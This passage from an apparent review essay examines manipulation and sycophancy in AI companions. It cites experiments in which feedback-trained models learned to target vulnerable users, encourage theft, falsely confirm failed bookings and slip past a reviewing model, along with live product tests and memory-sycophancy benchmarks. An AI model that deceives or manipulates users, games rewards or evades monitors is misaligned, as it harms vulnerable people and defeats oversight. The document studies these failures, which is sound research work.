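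The most influential account treats manipulation as hidden influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses a version of it, in which an AI system covertly steers someone towards an objective hidden from them. The plea only partly fits this account. The user can see that the companion is asking her to stay, but not that it asks because she is likely to give in. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) offers guilt trips as a counterexample to the account, because they are often done openly. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, also reject the requirement that the influence be hidden. They describe manipulation as an outside party deliberately changing someone's preferences without permission, and hold that a person can fall for it while knowing exactly how it works. This seems right for companions,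 because a notice saying "this character may ask you to stay" would not make the request easier to refuse.

A rival account defines manipulation by what happens in the person's mind. In the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define it as deliberately circumventing or weakening someone's capacity to reason. They call the result a "faulty mental state", a phrase from the philosopher Robert Noggle. If the companion feels nothing, a user's guilt about leaving it alone for the night is a good candidate for such a state, because the companion can't be lonely. But a companion that gives her true and relevant reasons to stay up is persuading her, even if those reasons also suit its maker.

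Both definitions include the word "deliberate", which seems to exclude the app. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* quotes a proposal that would avoid this problem by defining intention by function. Under it, a system intends a behaviour if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. The law may require even less. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent was never only a matter of someone's inner state, and that courts routinely infer or impute it.

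The functional test gives no clear answer for the goodnight plea. A model that works out step by step that this user will give in if it sounds hurt would pass the test, but one that has only learned to plead with people who sound lonely probably would not, even though the user's experience is the same. It is more useful to ask about the company. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that intent could be imputed from the designers or the product, or replaced by foreseeable harm, as in negligence. In the first week of its test, the company may not know where the extra 1.15 minutes come from. If it keeps the reply after an analyst has traced them to dependent users, it does so deliberately.

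The accounts also differ on harm. Akbulut and colleagues consider an attempt to manipulate someone harmful in itself, because it disrespects the person's reasoning, and they count any damage to the person's interests separately. They contrast this with the EU's AI Act, which bans manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Twenty minutes of lost sleep would hardly count as significant. *Manipulation and the AI Act* argues that such losses accumulate, as when evenings of scrolling add up to years.

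### Social reward hacking

AI researchers call it "reward hacking" when a system earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. The standard example is a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more mess to clean up. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to relationships. In "social reward hacking", an AI system uses social cues to shape what a user wants or perceives, raising a short-term reward at the expense of her long-term psychological well-being. The reward might be longer conversations, more personal disclosures or better ratings.

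Kirk and colleagues' examples include flattery that models learn as a by-product of training for approval, and Replika chatbots that tried to talk users out of deleting the app. They think the problem may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it. People can learn to spot a swindler, but an effect that builds up over months of pleasant conversation is much harder to notice. A relationship also affects what the user wants and how she judges the replies, the two things developers rely on to correct a model. She may rate her companion highly partly because she has grown fond of it.

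The word "hacking" can mislead, though. The robot with the vases fails its owner, who wanted a clean floor. A companion that pleads with a user and keeps her for another 20 minutes also fails her, but it is doing what the company wanted if the company's aim was to make users stay longer. Whether this is a technical fault or a business decision depends on the company's aim, which the user's experience doesn't reveal. The definition also requires a loss of long-term well-being, so a user who is better off for staying has not been subjected to social reward hacking, even if the plea bypassed her judgement.

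### Annoyed users leave

Companies have a reason to avoid manipulation, since people abandon products that annoy them. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a system at Pinterest that rewards recommendations that lead to further activity and penalises patterns of behaviour that predict poor long-term results. Companion apps face a real risk of losing users. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) found that many of them respond to goodbyes with guilt or similar tactics, and reports that they have very long sessions but lose many customers in the long run.

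The worked example already counts some of this loss, in the 5 minutes lost from each annoyed user, and targeting avoids it. So the objection must be that dependent users leave too. Suppose one of them would otherwise use the app for an hour a day for another 100 days, and the plea raises her chance of quitting tomorrow by one percentage point. The plea gains 20 minutes tonight but loses 60 on average later, so training over the full 100 days would remove it. But if the plea also makes her slightly more attached, so that she stays one minute longer each day, it gains roughly another 100 minutes, which makes it a net gain again. Tracking retention would not reveal this, because the people least able to leave stay longest.

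If the objection is right, models that companies judge over months should use fewer such tactics than models judged by the session, and users who receive pleas should quit sooner than similar users who do not. Under the incentive argument, companions should keep using the tactics on users who respond by staying.

### Memory alone optimises nothing

Storing notes about a user does not change a model's learned tendencies. A companion that had never learned from users' reactions would have no incentive to exploit a note about a user's loneliness.

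The objection is correct, and it narrows the incentive argument. In the worked example, training teaches the model to plead when pleading works, while memory helps it recognize when that is. A model without memory can still pick up clues from the current conversation, and a model with memory but no such training should have no tendency to exploit them. Adding notes should therefore not increase manipulation in a model that has not learned from user feedback, but should concentrate manipulation more on susceptible people in a model that has. If notes alone increased sycophancy, that would need another explanation, such as the model's general tendency to match the text in its context.

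The incentive to manipulate also depends on who provides the feedback. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about the paid annotators who rate its replies, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Meta's chatbot took its main reward from trained annotators, partly because user signals were noisy. An annotator who reads a stranger's conversation is unlikely to feel guilty about leaving it, so the incentive to target individuals should be weaker for such a chatbot than for a system that learns mainly from its own users' reactions. Annotators who prefer flattering replies could still teach a model to flatter everyone.

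Outsiders rarely know which kind of training a product has had. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) uses real companion conversations to infer the reward that would best explain the chatbots' replies. This method can show that a chatbot behaves as if it were maximising that reward, and whether it treats vulnerable users differently, but different rewards can explain the same behaviour, so it can't show that the company chose that one.

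### Taking the incentive out of the objective

The most hopeful reply is that developers can change what training maximises. Ashton and Franklin describe several proposals made for recommender systems. One scores the system against the preferences a person would have had without ever using it. Another treats the preference changes that random recommendations would produce as natural, and penalises changes that look unnatural by comparison. Ashton and Franklin object that some people want their preferences to change. Someone may want to like exercise or mushrooms, and training would penalise a system that helped.

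*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) takes a subtler approach. In its example, a person is standing on an agent's short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes that route. Under the modified training, the agent can still respond to where the person is, but its reward is calculated as though the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long route.

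For a companion, developers could treat the user's attachment in the same way. Training would then give no credit for extra use that came from making her more attached. This would remove the incentive to cultivate dependence, but not the incentive to exploit dependence that already exists, as the goodnight plea does. To remove that incentive too, developers would have to treat her passing feelings of guilt the same way, and then perhaps her amusement and relief, until the companion got no credit for cheering her up either. Conversation works by changing people's states of mind, so someone has to decide which changes are legitimate.

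Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find flaws in all of them. Scoring every reply by the user's initial preferences can lock those preferences in. A therapy chatbot trained this way may keep encouraging a man's unhealthy thoughts because he endorsed them at the start, even though he would otherwise have come to doubt them. Scoring by his final preferences leaves the system free to shape them. One of the paper's own proposals permits influence only if every version of the person that the system could produce would prefer the result to having no system at all. That would rule out the plea if the user's earlier, independent self objected to it. But in many cases only a system that does nothing would pass.

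Ashton and Franklin would ask people about their meta-preferences, meaning what they want to want. A user might enjoy late-night conversations but wish she didn't, and a companion that took this into account would let her go to bed. They concede that a system could then try to change her meta-preferences. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) instead proposes tracking users over time and turning signs of harm, such as declining skills, into constraints or rewards for training. This resembles the penalty for harm in the worked example and has the same weakness if the measurements miss some of the harm.

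A penalty could still work well enough in practice despite these flaws. If it does, a model trained with one should manipulate less in general, including in ways the penalty does not measure and with the small group of users for whom manipulation brings the most reward. If the model instead stops pleading openly but learns a subtler way to keep the same people awake, it still has an incentive to manipulate.

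## Experiments that train models on users' reactions

The most direct test of the incentive argument is to train a model on users' reactions and see what it learns. Academic researchers have mostly done this with a second language model simulating the user, which lets them decide which users are vulnerable without harming anyone. Companies have done it with real customers, but they mainly report how much people use or like the product.

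### Simulated thumbs up and thumbs down

Williams and colleagues ran the experiment that later ones build on. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, and trained it in rounds:

1. The model took part in 160 simulated conversations, each one or two exchanges long.
2. Another model, instructed to take the user's perspective, rated each reply from 1 to 10. The reward was the average rating, weighted by the probability the rater gave to each number: r = 1·P(1) + 2·P(2) + … + 10·P(10).
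3. The top sixteenth of the conversations stood in for those that real users would mark with a thumbs up, and the bottom sixteenth for those they would mark with a thumbs down. The researchers discarded the rest.
4. They adjusted the model so that it produced more replies like the top ones and fewer like the bottom ones. The adjusted model then began the next round, and training stopped when the ratings levelled off.

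Before training, the model behaved well apart from some bad advice and a habit of agreeing with people about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training in all four settings the researchers built.

In the therapy setting, users describe a problem such as drinking, gambling or theft and want to be told they can carry on, and the model learned to tell them so. One simulated user, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards, was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to buy more cards. The trained model called her plan clever and told her to watch the inventory so that no one would notice.

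In the booking setting, a user asks for a flight or a restaurant table, and the booking tool fails without the user seeing it. Simulated users gave low ratings to replies that admitted the error. The model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through, to act as if it had never tried to book, or to talk them out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

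Users in the advice setting were wondering whether to try something risky for the first time, such as smoking or gambling. The researchers arranged the simulation so that users who went ahead had a good time and rated later replies more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. In the political setting, it learned to agree strongly with whatever the user believed, including extreme views.

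These results support different parts of the incentive argument. In the therapy and political settings, the model gives users an answer they already want, which is sycophancy. In the booking setting, it plainly deceives them. Only the advice setting tests whether a model will change what a user does to get a better rating afterwards, and the delay there is a single exchange. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten exchanges, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much. Their experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether models slowly cultivate dependence, as the theory predicts for long horizons.

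### When one user in fifty is vulnerable

Williams and colleagues mixed two kinds of user in their therapy chatbot experiment, because it's implausible that every user would reward a chatbot for encouraging a relapse. Users described in stored notes as "gullible" or too dependent on the chatbot rewarded harmful encouragement. Those described as independent preferred sound advice.

Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the vulnerable group shrank. The goodnight plea in the earlier worked example relied on the same targeting, and here training produced it without anyone designing it.

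The word "gullible" might have made the task too easy, so the researchers varied the clue, this time with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users. In one version, vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the red group faster than it had learned to target gullible users, perhaps because a note that someone is gullible makes a safety-trained model more careful. In another version, the model had no stored notes and both groups opened with identical messages, so it had to identify vulnerable users from the conversation. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with other users.

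Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model nearly always justified harmful encouragement by appealing to the user's well-being, and it often described manipulating the user for the user's own good. On the functional definition of intention, that looks like planning. But they point out that written reasoning may not match the process that produces a reply, and they suspect that training distorted the reasoning to fit the behaviour it rewarded.

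### Failed remedies and reassuring tests

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies that a company might reasonably use. One was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, which barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting.

They also had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, review the conversations and remove harmful ones before training, which helped in some settings. In the booking setting, the filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. The reviewer often missed this, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive. In the therapy and political settings, the reviewer caught most of the bad conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through.

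Standard safety tests gave little warning of the harmful behaviour, as the trained models' scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity often hardly changed. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original model. One sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a wrong one. A model that behaves badly only with lonely gamblers could still pass. Adding safety examples made the scores more misleading, because it improved them without removing the behaviour.

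The company that trains the model can find the problem more easily than an outsider can, because it can inspect replies to the kinds of users the model was trained on. An outsider running a general test would have to guess which users to imitate.

### How much the simulated users resemble people

The researchers designed their simulated users to be vulnerable. They told the rating model what each user wanted, and in the advice setting they made risky choices turn out well. The experiment shows what training does if some people reward a chatbot for encouraging them to steal, but not whether people do.

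Williams and colleagues accept this, but reply that, given the 2% result, their conclusion needs only a small minority of such users. That is a fair answer to the complaint that most people are more sensible, but it doesn't address how consistently the simulated minority behaves. Each simulated vulnerable user rates every reply according to the same taste, whereas real people seldom rate replies and may do so for unrelated reasons.

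*PRISM-X* (2026) compares human and simulated users in experiments on personalised training. It found that the model is more sycophantic than human users but less sycophantic than simulated ones, which are highly sycophantic from their first response and become more so as the conversation continues. Simulated users also try harder than people do to form a bond.

In conversations between real people and models, when one side becomes more sycophantic, the other tends to as well. But when a simulated user became more sycophantic, the model became slightly less so in its next reply. Simulated users may therefore also exaggerate how eager people are at the start of a conversation and miss how people and models reinforce each other's sycophancy over time. The exaggerated eagerness matters more for Williams and colleagues, whose conversations last one or two exchanges, while the missing reinforcement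 would matter more for simulating a companion that someone uses for months.

Evidence from real people is thinner and concerns milder harms. Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human approval learned to mislead the people judging their answers to factual and coding questions. The models had no history with those judges, so it is reasonable to expect that a model could mislead its own users at least as effectively, but the study did not test that.

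### What later experiments changed

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted the therapy, advice and political settings and trained 11 models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Half of the simulated users in each setting were vulnerable. A separate model scored how harmful each reply was, and the study measured targeting as the difference between the two groups:

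gap = harm to vulnerable users − harm to other users

Models again targeted vulnerable users, but the effect of model size depended on the setting. In the therapy setting, larger models targeted these users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and the largest gap during training. Larger models targeted them more in the advice setting, where the correlation was +0.81, and in the political setting, where it was +0.72.

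The reversal is puzzling because the therapy and advice settings are so similar. To explain it, the researchers changed the advice setting step by step until it resembled the therapy one. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and harm. Larger models became clearly safer only when the researchers also stated the user's vulnerability outright and removed differences in writing style. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit warning, and they are also better at noticing from a user's phrasing that the user is seeking approval.

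That finding is a concern for AI companions. Most people who use AI for company use a general assistant, which has no instruction to act as a therapist and no label identifying fragile users, but does have access to the user's writing style. The study's advice setting is closer to this situation than its therapy setting, though even the largest model in the study is small by current standards.

The study also found that a model could score well without doing harm, because simulated users gave higher ratings for harmless things too, such as being asked a question. Several larger models did this in the therapy setting. Safety training protected them, since two mid-sized models without it exploited vulnerable users about as much as the smallest chat models did.

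The training method may affect how long that protection lasts. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, so a model could only build on behaviour that it already produced fairly often. Williams and colleagues picked the extremes from 160 conversations, so a single exceptionally successful reply could enter the training data. A company that searches millions of conversations for the best-received replies is using something closer to the second method.

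The models' behaviour before training did not predict which of them would go wrong. One model with 4 billion parameters showed no targeting for the first half of its training, then showed more than the two smallest models. Most of the seven safety tests did not predict the results either. A sycophancy test predicted the results well in the advice setting but not in the therapy setting.

El and Zou (2025) found similar effects in *Moloch's Bargain* when they trained models to win over audiences of simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% rise in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. These models had no relationship with anyone, so the study provides no evidence about dependence, but it makes it less likely that the earlier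 results are specific to the therapy and booking scripts.

### Chai's tests on its own customers

By 2023, Chai was using real users' reactions to train a reward model that chose among its chatbot's draft replies. Irvine and colleagues tested the chatbot with and without the reward model on groups of 10,000 new users. The reward model increased the number of messages users sent per session by up to 70% and retention by more than 30%.

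The two headline figures invite the conclusion that longer conversations made people come back. A 30-day test of three reward models, each trained to predict a different reaction, suggests otherwise:

| Reaction the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a fresh reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
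| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. Choosing replies that users didn't want to replace improved retention about twice as much, though it hardly lengthened sessions. This partly supports the argument that companies have a commercial reason to avoid annoying people.

Star ratings produced a similar result. Users gave four stars, the maximum, to 84% of the replies they rated. A reward model trained to predict whether a reply would get at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%. One trained to predict four stars lengthened them by 1.2%, which was within the margin of error, so avoiding bad replies seems to have mattered more than finding excellent ones.

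The test measured use, so its results don't distinguish delighted customers from dependent ones. The simplest label, whether the user wrote back, can also train a system to keep people talking when they want to stop, even if Chai didn't intend it. If a user says she is going to bed, "Sleep well" would usually end the conversation and count as a failure, while a question about tomorrow would often count as a success.

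Chai kept the method. *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes three modest chatbots that took random turns in the same conversation, each with a reward model choosing its replies. Over a 30-day test, the mixture beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5 on engagement and retention. Users evidently weren't put off by a character whose replies came from three different models. Lu and colleagues took the result as a sign that users found the mixture more engaging, entertaining and useful, although time spent and return visits are weak evidence of usefulness.

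### Meta's training for "love" reactions

Meta ran the clearest public test of how a model changes when it is trained partly on users' approval. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict this "love" reaction, using a million replies, 100,000 of which had received one. They then trained three versions of a chatbot, differing only in the weight given to predicted hearts alongside helpfulness and safety, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

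| Version | Weight on "love" | Change in love reactions | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

Love reactions are rare, at about one per thousand replies, so the 28% rise amounts to roughly 280 more per million replies. The change in the chatbot's manner was easier to see, as it became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, where people had already given the most. The training therefore had its strongest effect on people who were using the chatbot for company.

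As a side effect, the aggressive version started ending conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish, it replied with a goodbye and good wishes, and did so again each time the user typed more. People often leave a heart as they sign off, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one, so the model learned to say goodbye as well as to be warm. Both love-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

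Chai and Meta were each trying to capture whether people liked a reply, but Chai's simplest label counts a farewell as a failure, while Meta's heart rewards it. The two signals therefore push a chatbot in opposite directions when a user might leave, so training on users' reactions has no single typical result such as clinginess. Predicting what a companion will learn requires knowing which reaction the company counts and what else tends to happen just before it.

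The needless goodbyes were easy to notice because they were silly, but other effects were less visible. The reward model sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals, since people seldom give a heart to a chatbot that has just refused a request. It was also poor at telling true answers from false ones. Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety and helpfulness rewards to limit these tendencies, but both scores still fell as the weight on love reactions rose.

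The study did not test whether the model targeted vulnerable users. If 2% of the users who left hearts were vulnerable in the way Williams and colleagues imagined, and they left hearts as often as others did, they would account for about 2,000 of the 100,000 examples. It is not known whether a reward model could learn their tastes from so few examples. If it did, the effect would barely change averages over a million prompts.

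### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-known failure of this kind involved ChatGPT, a general assistant. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it praised almost anything they said. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In a post on 2 May, OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs up and thumbs down that users gave in ChatGPT. The company believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and noted that users' ratings can favour agreeable replies. It said that besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

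The update had scored well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the release checks tested specifically for sycophancy. The small group of users who tried it early seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. The company later said that it should have paid more attention to those testers, and promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release.

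OpenAI's case is the closest real counterpart to the simulated experiments, since the ratings came from ordinary users and the model did become more sycophantic. It is weaker evidence about cause than Meta's test because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no comparison in which only the ratings differed. We therefore have only the company's own judgement of how much the ratings contributed. *Position* treats OpenAI's withdrawals of flattering updates as a sign that the problem is not a rare edge case. The withdrawals show that the problem can reach a very widely used product, but they are little evidence of how often it does.

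The failure was also easy to notice because everyone got the flattery, so people could compare screenshots and complain together. If an update flattered only a few isolated users, they would have much less to compare.

### What companion firms disclose

Nie and colleagues at Meta give the fullest public account from 2026 of how a company trains social chatbots. Their stated goal for Meta's AI characters is to improve the breadth and depth of user engagement. Breadth is the share of days on which people use the characters, and depth is the average amount of use among those who do. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch improved on the previous version.

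The exception, version 12, shows how the method can fail to achieve its own goal. A reward model trained on users' conversations preferred the new chatbot's replies to the old one's 70.7% of the time, but in the live test, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely moved. The chatbot had learned to produce replies that the reward model rated more highly than people did, partly by using a lot of emojis. Meta now treats a preference rate above 65% as a warning sign.

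That safeguard protects engagement and isn't designed to keep users from engaging too much. Meta did track other qualities, including safety violations, false refusals, preachiness and how well characters followed instructions, but its report includes no measures of loneliness, dependence or lost sleep.

Average use can also hide which users account for a gain. Suppose 98 people use a companion for one hour a week and two use it for ten hours each, a total of 118 hours. If the two heavy users double their use and nobody else changes, the total rises to 138 hours and average depth rises by 17%. Meta's version 11 raised depth by 18.2%. Nothing suggests that a few heavy users produced that result, and breadth, which a small group can't change as easily, rose by 4.5% in the same test. But the published figures would look much the same if heavy users had produced most of the gain in depth.

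Other companion firms have published less. Nie and colleagues name Character.AI, Chai, Talkie and Replika as comparable products and call the development of such models "largely opaque". *When Chatbots Accommodate* notes that platforms rarely disclose what their training rewards, and that what they do disclose often doesn't predict how the product behaves. So it isn't known how many companions learn from their users' reactions, or which reactions they learn from.

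The simulations show that training on users' reactions can produce targeted manipulation, and in live tests it changed how real products treat people. No published experiment has checked whether a product trained on real reactions treats vulnerable users worse than others. A company could test this with data it already has. It would compare a version trained on reactions with an otherwise identical version trained without them, looking at how each replies to people who say they are lonely, in debt or trying to go to bed.

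## Tests of models that are given a memory of the user

A companion can become more agreeable without being retrained, because the software around the model can change what it reads before it replies. Researchers test for this by asking the same model the same question with and without notes about the user.

### From old conversations to a new reply

Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, describe the usual process in three steps, slightly simplified here:

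M = Extract(D),  R = Retrieve(q, M),  y = G(q, R)

A memory system extracts notes from the user's past conversations. When the user sends a new message, the system retrieves the notes that seem related to it, and the model writes its reply from the message and those notes. Some products skip the retrieval step. According to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), instructions that people have extracted from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini suggest that these assistants usually load a fixed set of notes at the start of every conversation.

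Suppose the woman whose manager criticised her has drafted a message to the whole team explaining why the manager was wrong, and asks a model whether to send it tonight. Given only the question, the model might advise her to sleep on it and talk to the manager privately first. Suppose the model also has a profile containing notes that she values directness, feels her manager undermines her, and is trying to stop apologising for other people's mistakes. It might then reply that she has worked hard at standing up for herself, that the message is direct and fair, and that she should send it.

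Those notes have no bearing on how the team will take the message, but they are part of the model's input and hint at the answer she would like. Products may also instruct the model to use them. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) examined attention, the weights that control how much each part of the input feeds into the next word. Models gave stored notes more than twice as much attention as the user's question, even after the researchers adjusted for length.

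Notes can also leave out what the companion said. For example, a note might record only how the user felt about her manager, and not the companion's point that the manager had criticised two other people that week. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) think this loss is the main reason memory systems make models more sycophantic. They simulated conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief, then counted how often a model abandoned a correct answer for one that fitted the belief. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did so 5.7% of the time when it had the full conversation, and 41.2% of the time when it had only notes from Mem0, a commercial memory system.

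Objections from the assistant made almost no difference to Mem0's results. The rate was 43.7% when the assistant had supported the user's mistake in the original conversation and 42.1% when it had criticised the mistake. The rate fell to 6.9% if the user then accepted the criticism. The assistant's objections did change the results of another system, Zep, so a memory system doesn't have to discard them.

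### Two weeks of students' conversations

Most of these tests use invented users. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) instead had 38 US college students spend two weeks asking a chatbot whatever they would normally ask an AI. The students sent an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models either a student's conversations or a profile based on them, and measured two kinds of sycophancy.

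Agreement sycophancy means being too affirming. To measure it, the researchers asked for advice on ten everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum, where readers had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong. Another model classified the replies, and its judgements matched the majority of three human annotators in 81.5% of a sample.

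| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with conversations (points) | Change with profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

The profile affected the first three models much more than the conversations did, although it contained less information. But it also came with an instruction to personalise, which Jain and colleagues suspect mattered more than the facts about the student. Llama's result is less reliable than the others, because 38% of the students' conversations made the model produce gibberish and had to be excluded. GPT 5.1 read about the user without becoming significantly more agreeable, at least on these ten conflicts.

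Perspective sycophancy means mirroring the user's outlook. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explained policies on US political topics with and without access to a student's conversations. The students rated how closely each explanation reflected their own views on a four-point scale. Access to the conversations made no significant difference on average, but explanations moved towards a student's views when the model could infer those views. Ratings were a quarter to half a point higher when the model had a very accurate picture of the student's politics than when it had none.

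### Advice and debate

In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) measured warmth and independence separately in nine models, because a model can comfort someone and still tell them they are wrong. Each model answered a question with and without a randomly assembled persona describing the user's age, job, personality and so on. Another model then compared the two replies, so a score of 50% means the persona made no difference.

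On personal advice, the personalised reply was more emotionally validating in 65.8% of pairs and more hedged in 70.0%, but more accepting of the user's framing of the problem in only 26.8%. Models used the persona to suggest a different explanation of the problem, which supports the hope that a companion with notes on the user has better grounds to disagree.

In debates, by contrast, personalisation made the model less independent. The personalised reply was more open to the user's position in 70.4% of pairs. Kelley and Riedl attribute the difference to the model's role, arguing that an adviser uses personal details to diagnose, while a peer uses them to get along. If they are right, companions would be more prone to this loss of independence than advisers, since most are presented as friends. But the study didn't put the same question to a model in both roles, so the difference may come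 from the tasks. Personalisation also didn't increase independence in moral judgements, even though the study classes them as advice.

The researchers also had one model argue against a copy of itself for ten rounds. The defending model gave up its position significantly more often when rebuttals were based on the opponent's invented personal experiences, but not when it was told about the opponent's persona.

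### Knowing the user or just reading more

Long inputs can degrade a model's replies whatever they contain, so some of the effect might come from length rather than personal information. Jain and colleagues checked this by giving models unrelated conversations as long as the students'. Agreement sycophancy still rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 in GPT 4.1 Mini. Extra text may therefore account for much of the effect of full conversations in these models, but it can't explain the larger effect of the profiles, which were far shorter. Mem0's notes averaged 47 tokens (word fragments) per question.

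Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compared 14 models in the most thorough test, *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They wrote 3,298 messages, each making a claim that a particular invented user might want a model to endorse, and measured how often models agreed when they should have objected. The table shows how placing different kinds of text before the message changed that rate.

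| Text before the message | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Profile of the matching user | +6.97 |
| Matching profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.53 |
| Matching profile, then long technical text | +2.42 |
| Long personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Profile of a different user | little change |
| Long technical text alone | −1.45 |

Length alone slightly reduced agreement, and someone else's profile had little effect. The user's own profile raised agreement in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). Personal conversation raised agreement even when it came from a different user, so some of the effect seems to come from sociable text in general.

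The researchers wrote each claim to suit its user, so a "matching" profile may have worked because it supported that claim, not because the model understood the person better. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report results consistent with this in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*. They took 1,000 questions that had drawn sycophantic replies and tried each with 20 different sets of personal information. The sycophancy was a general tendency in 57.8% of cases and specific to one profile in only 5.5%. But when they reversed the preference stated in a profile, 94.8% of replies switched to the opposite side.

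A detailed profile of the user is therefore unnecessary, since one line giving the answer she favours can be enough. This may also explain why Kelley and Riedl's personas helped models to challenge people seeking advice, since a random list of traits rarely reveals what someone wants to hear.

The notes affect a model's replies only if the model is inclined to follow them. All these models had already been trained to make their replies more acceptable to people, so the tests can't show how notes would affect a model without that training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for the source of the inclination in three collections of human ratings and found only a slight preference for agreement. Raters preferred the more agreeable of two replies more often than the less agreeable one, by 1.5 to 10.6 points, and often in cases where agreement was appropriate.

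Automated judges may add to the problem. When the researchers asked a model to write marking criteria for "supportiveness", its criteria rewarded replies that validated the user's views. They trained a small model on criteria for 20 values chosen because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. It agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often than when trained on criteria for the opposite values.

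### The best and worst benchmark results

OP-Bench contains 1,700 test items built around 20 users. It measures whether a model brings personal details into answers to unrelated questions, repeats itself, or gives in to the user's false facts, one-sided values and invented memories. Adding memory lowered the overall score in every combination of model and memory system. The drops ranged from 26.2%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash with a simple retrieval system, to 61.1%.

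Fewer than a quarter of the test items concern sycophancy, so the separate results are more useful here. GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting false facts, where 100 means complete resistance, fell from 81.0 without memory to 37.8 with a system called MemU. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell less, from 88.6 to 62.0 with MemOS.

MemSyco-Bench also tests whether models use memory when they should. Its five tasks involve factual questions, notes that don't apply to the current request, notes that conflict with evidence, preferences that have changed, and requests where personalisation helps. On factual questions, the newer of its two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gave sycophantic answers 18.7% of the time without memory. Across seven memory systems, the rate ranged from 32.0% with A-Mem to 42.7% with MemGPT. The smaller Qwen3-8B gave sycophantic answers 27.4% of the time without memory and 44.5% to 64.7%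 of the time with it.

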